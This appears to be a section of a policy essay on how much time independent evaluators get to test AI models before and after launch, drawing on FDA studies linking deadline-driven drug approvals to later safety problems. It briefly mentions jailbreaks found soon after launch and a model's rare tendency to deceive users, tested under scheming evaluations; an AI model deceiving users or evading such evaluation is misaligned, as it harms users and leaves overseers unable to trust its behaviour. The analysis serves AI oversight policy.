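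In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if the FDA withdrew it or gave it a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

The FDA then found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five warnings, but pointed out that the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, or roughly 13 drugs against 11. With numbers this small, a few corrections reduced the ratio between the rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

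The dispute continued after the corrections. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more problems later. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this data also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. With cleaned data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later problems. Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, had also answered the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken part in the dispute.

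Two studies published in 2017 also disagreed. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, examined 219 drugs in an internal FDA database and found that the time window of the review did not predict a later boxed warning or withdrawal. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) examined 222 drugs and found 1.9 times as many safety events after approvals near the deadline (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05). The second study also counted safety communications, a milder action that made up 59 of its 123 events. Counting them gave it more events to analyze, which may explain part of the difference.

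Downing and colleagues also found fewer than half as many events for drugs the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone was not the problem in their data. Simple cases may go through quickly and turn out well, while a reviewer who is still unsure near the deadline has to settle the remaining questions in a hurry. Carpenter and colleagues suspected something similar. Their evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut into the last stage of a review, when the FDA decides what the label will say and how to manage the drug's risks.

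Even informal deadlines seem to affect drug approvals. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15 percent of US approvals came in December, about twice the share of an average month. US approvals also rose before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while the reverse held in Asian countries. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, even after controls for disease, market size and several other factors.

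Cohen and colleagues estimated very roughly that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so they could not say whether the rush did harm overall. They suspect that regulators under pressure approve drugs instead of rejecting them partly because everyone can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear.

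Deadlines clearly bunch decisions together. They plausibly also make decisions worse, but this is disputed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a recent research review, still describes the link as potential.

The comparison with AI is loose. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, whereas METR and Apollo can only report what they find. The FDA also agrees to its deadlines, while an AI developer sets its own launch date and can move it. Drug reviewers mostly read the results of trials that took five to ten years, but AI evaluators often must produce the evidence themselves in a few days. These differences probably make AI evaluators more vulnerable to a deadline than drug reviewers are.

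However, an AI developer that rushes its safeguards may learn of their flaws sooner than a drug maker would learn of a safety problem. Among the drugs in Downing and colleagues' study that had a safety event, the median time to the first one was 4.2 years, while outsiders can find a jailbreak within days of a model's launch. The developer won't get such quick feedback about a rare tendency to deceive, which is more like a side effect that takes years to notice.

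The finding about labels is the most useful for AI. A system card is partly like a drug label, because it tells users what testers found and how far they can rely on it. Evaluators who run out of time may still report a score, but the caveats, the checks on odd results and the advice about safe use are easy to cut in the last few days.

### On launch day: freer researchers and a committed developer

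With same-day access, researchers don't need the developer's goodwill to begin, and a developer can't shut all of them out. Whoever publishes first gets most of the attention, so researchers have reason to seek quick, striking results in the first week, such as a jailbreak with a screenshot. A careful measurement of how often the model misleads users takes longer and may appear after journalists have moved on to another model.

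Delaying a launch costs the developer some sales, but withdrawing a model after launch would also break promises and disrupt products that customers have begun to build on it. The easiest response to a critical finding at that point is usually to block the particular example and keep selling the model. Researchers can tell whether this fix works only if they keep testing after the publicity has faded.

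Same-day access may still improve testing before release, because a developer has more reason to look for embarrassing flaws if it expects thousands of people to examine its model on the first day. In terms of the model above, independent researchers increase the developer's share of the harm by making the public more likely to trace it to the product. They have this effect even if they find nothing, as long as the developer believes they might.

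### After customers: revenue before scrutiny

If researchers have to wait, the developer earns money from the model before anyone independent can criticise it. If the invented figure of $5 million a day is all sales, a 60-day wait would bring in $300 million. By the time a critical paper appears, the developer may have a new version and can answer, perhaps correctly, that the results describe an old product. A company that could always give this answer would have little reason to help researchers start earlier.

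Partner companies with early access are unlikely to publicize the model's faults, because early access gives them an advantage over competitors that they could lose by falling out with the developer. They have good reason to report a fault that affects their own work, but they would probably do so privately.

Developers also have legitimate reasons for making researchers wait. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that withholding all outside access until deployment minimizes security risks and the burden on staff. An evaluator that works for several companies may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. The developer bears these risks and burdens immediately, while most of the benefits of outside testing go to other people.

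Late access rewards researchers for work that will outlast a single version, such as a new test or a general explanation of why models fail. Academic careers already depend on publishing this kind of work. It may be very valuable for the next model, but it does little to protect customers of the current one.

### Would fixed minimum windows help?

A rule that guarantees evaluators 20 business days would prevent the developer from deciding how much time they get. If the developer delayed release for that whole period, or 28 calendar days, evaluators would have a 94 percent chance of finding the flaw in the example. The net benefit would be $236 million, only $10 million less than with the ideal wait of 21 days. So a minimum that is somewhat too long costs little compared with no wait at all. Applying the same rule to every competitor would also make it harder for one of them to gain by skipping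 the tests.

A fixed window works badly for small updates. If the chance of a serious flaw were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, the same 28-day window would avoid about $19 million in expected harm and cost $140 million. A sensible rule therefore has to exempt minor updates, which rewards developers for describing updates as minor, so someone other than the developer would need to check the exemptions.

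A minimum window can also turn into a deadline. If developers always launch on day 21, evaluators will hurry to finish by day 20, and the drug studies give some reason to worry about decisions made close to a deadline. Starting the clock only when the evaluator has a working model, and stopping it whenever access breaks down, would help. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation and follow common standards instead of negotiating every term each time. Both steps would leave more of the window for tests.

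Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading drug approvals more evenly over the year. AI developers compete on launch dates, so they are unlikely to agree to space out their launches, but they could tell evaluators their provisional dates in confidence. An evaluator that expected two launches in one week could then plan for them or say early that it couldn't take both.

### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

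Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay evaluators without letting each developer choose whom it pays. Insurers or business customers in sensitive fields could pay them. Developers could also pay a levy or contribute to a common fund, with a regulator or an independent body managing the money. Even a levy of 0.1 percent of turnover would raise $50 million a year from a company with $50 billion in turnover, which is a lot for a field this small.

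Insurers have good reason to want accurate tests, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care most about losses they would have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer, like the developer, has less financial reason to test for harm above that amount. A common fund could pay for tests of larger dangers, though its managers would then decide which evaluators to pay and which dangers to test for. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work, and they recommend more research instead of choosing one.

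Pooled funding also doesn't solve the problem of access, because an evaluator with a secure income can still be left out of the next round of tests. So having an independent body assign evaluators to each model probably matters more than changing how they are paid. Under that arrangement, a developer couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or quietly drop a critical one.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for federally funded assessors would partly achieve this for government reviews. However, a body that assigns evaluators needs enough good ones to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models. For a specialised subject such as scheming, there might be only two or three suitable organisations, all of which the developers already know.

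Assignment would also work poorly if the developer could still decide how much to cooperate. A company that had to accept an evaluator it disliked could answer questions slowly and provide a badly configured model. The assigning body would need the power to extend the tests when this happened. It would also need rules for its own staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before staff move between developers and auditors, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

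### Staged release that depends on results

A developer can also launch to a small group first and widen access only if tests go well. This makes waiting cheaper because some customers are already paying. If a limited release earned half as much as a full one, the cost of each day's delay in the example would fall to $2.5 million. The developer with a 25 percent share would then extend the limited stage to 14 days, and the one with a 10 percent share would accept about 5 days. This assumes that a small, carefully chosen group of customers causes little harm during the limited stage.

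Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved during a rush get another review before the final go-ahead. For AI, the evaluator could repeat its main tests on the version the first customers are using. It could also follow up on reports from real use before millions more people get the model.

The hard part is deciding what happens when the results are bad. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company tied release to a test result: reaching the critical level of cyber ability meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards. But OpenAI defined that level, ran much of the testing and decided whether the safeguards were strong enough. A release condition independent of the company would have to specify the tests and the required results in advance, and give someone outside the company the final say on whether the model had met them.

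Staged release can also reward developers for delaying general availability. If partners pay well for exclusive access, the developer may be content to keep the model in the limited stage, and researchers who have to wait for general availability will wait longer. The rule would have to give independent evaluators access at the start of the limited stage, on terms that let them publish before it ends.
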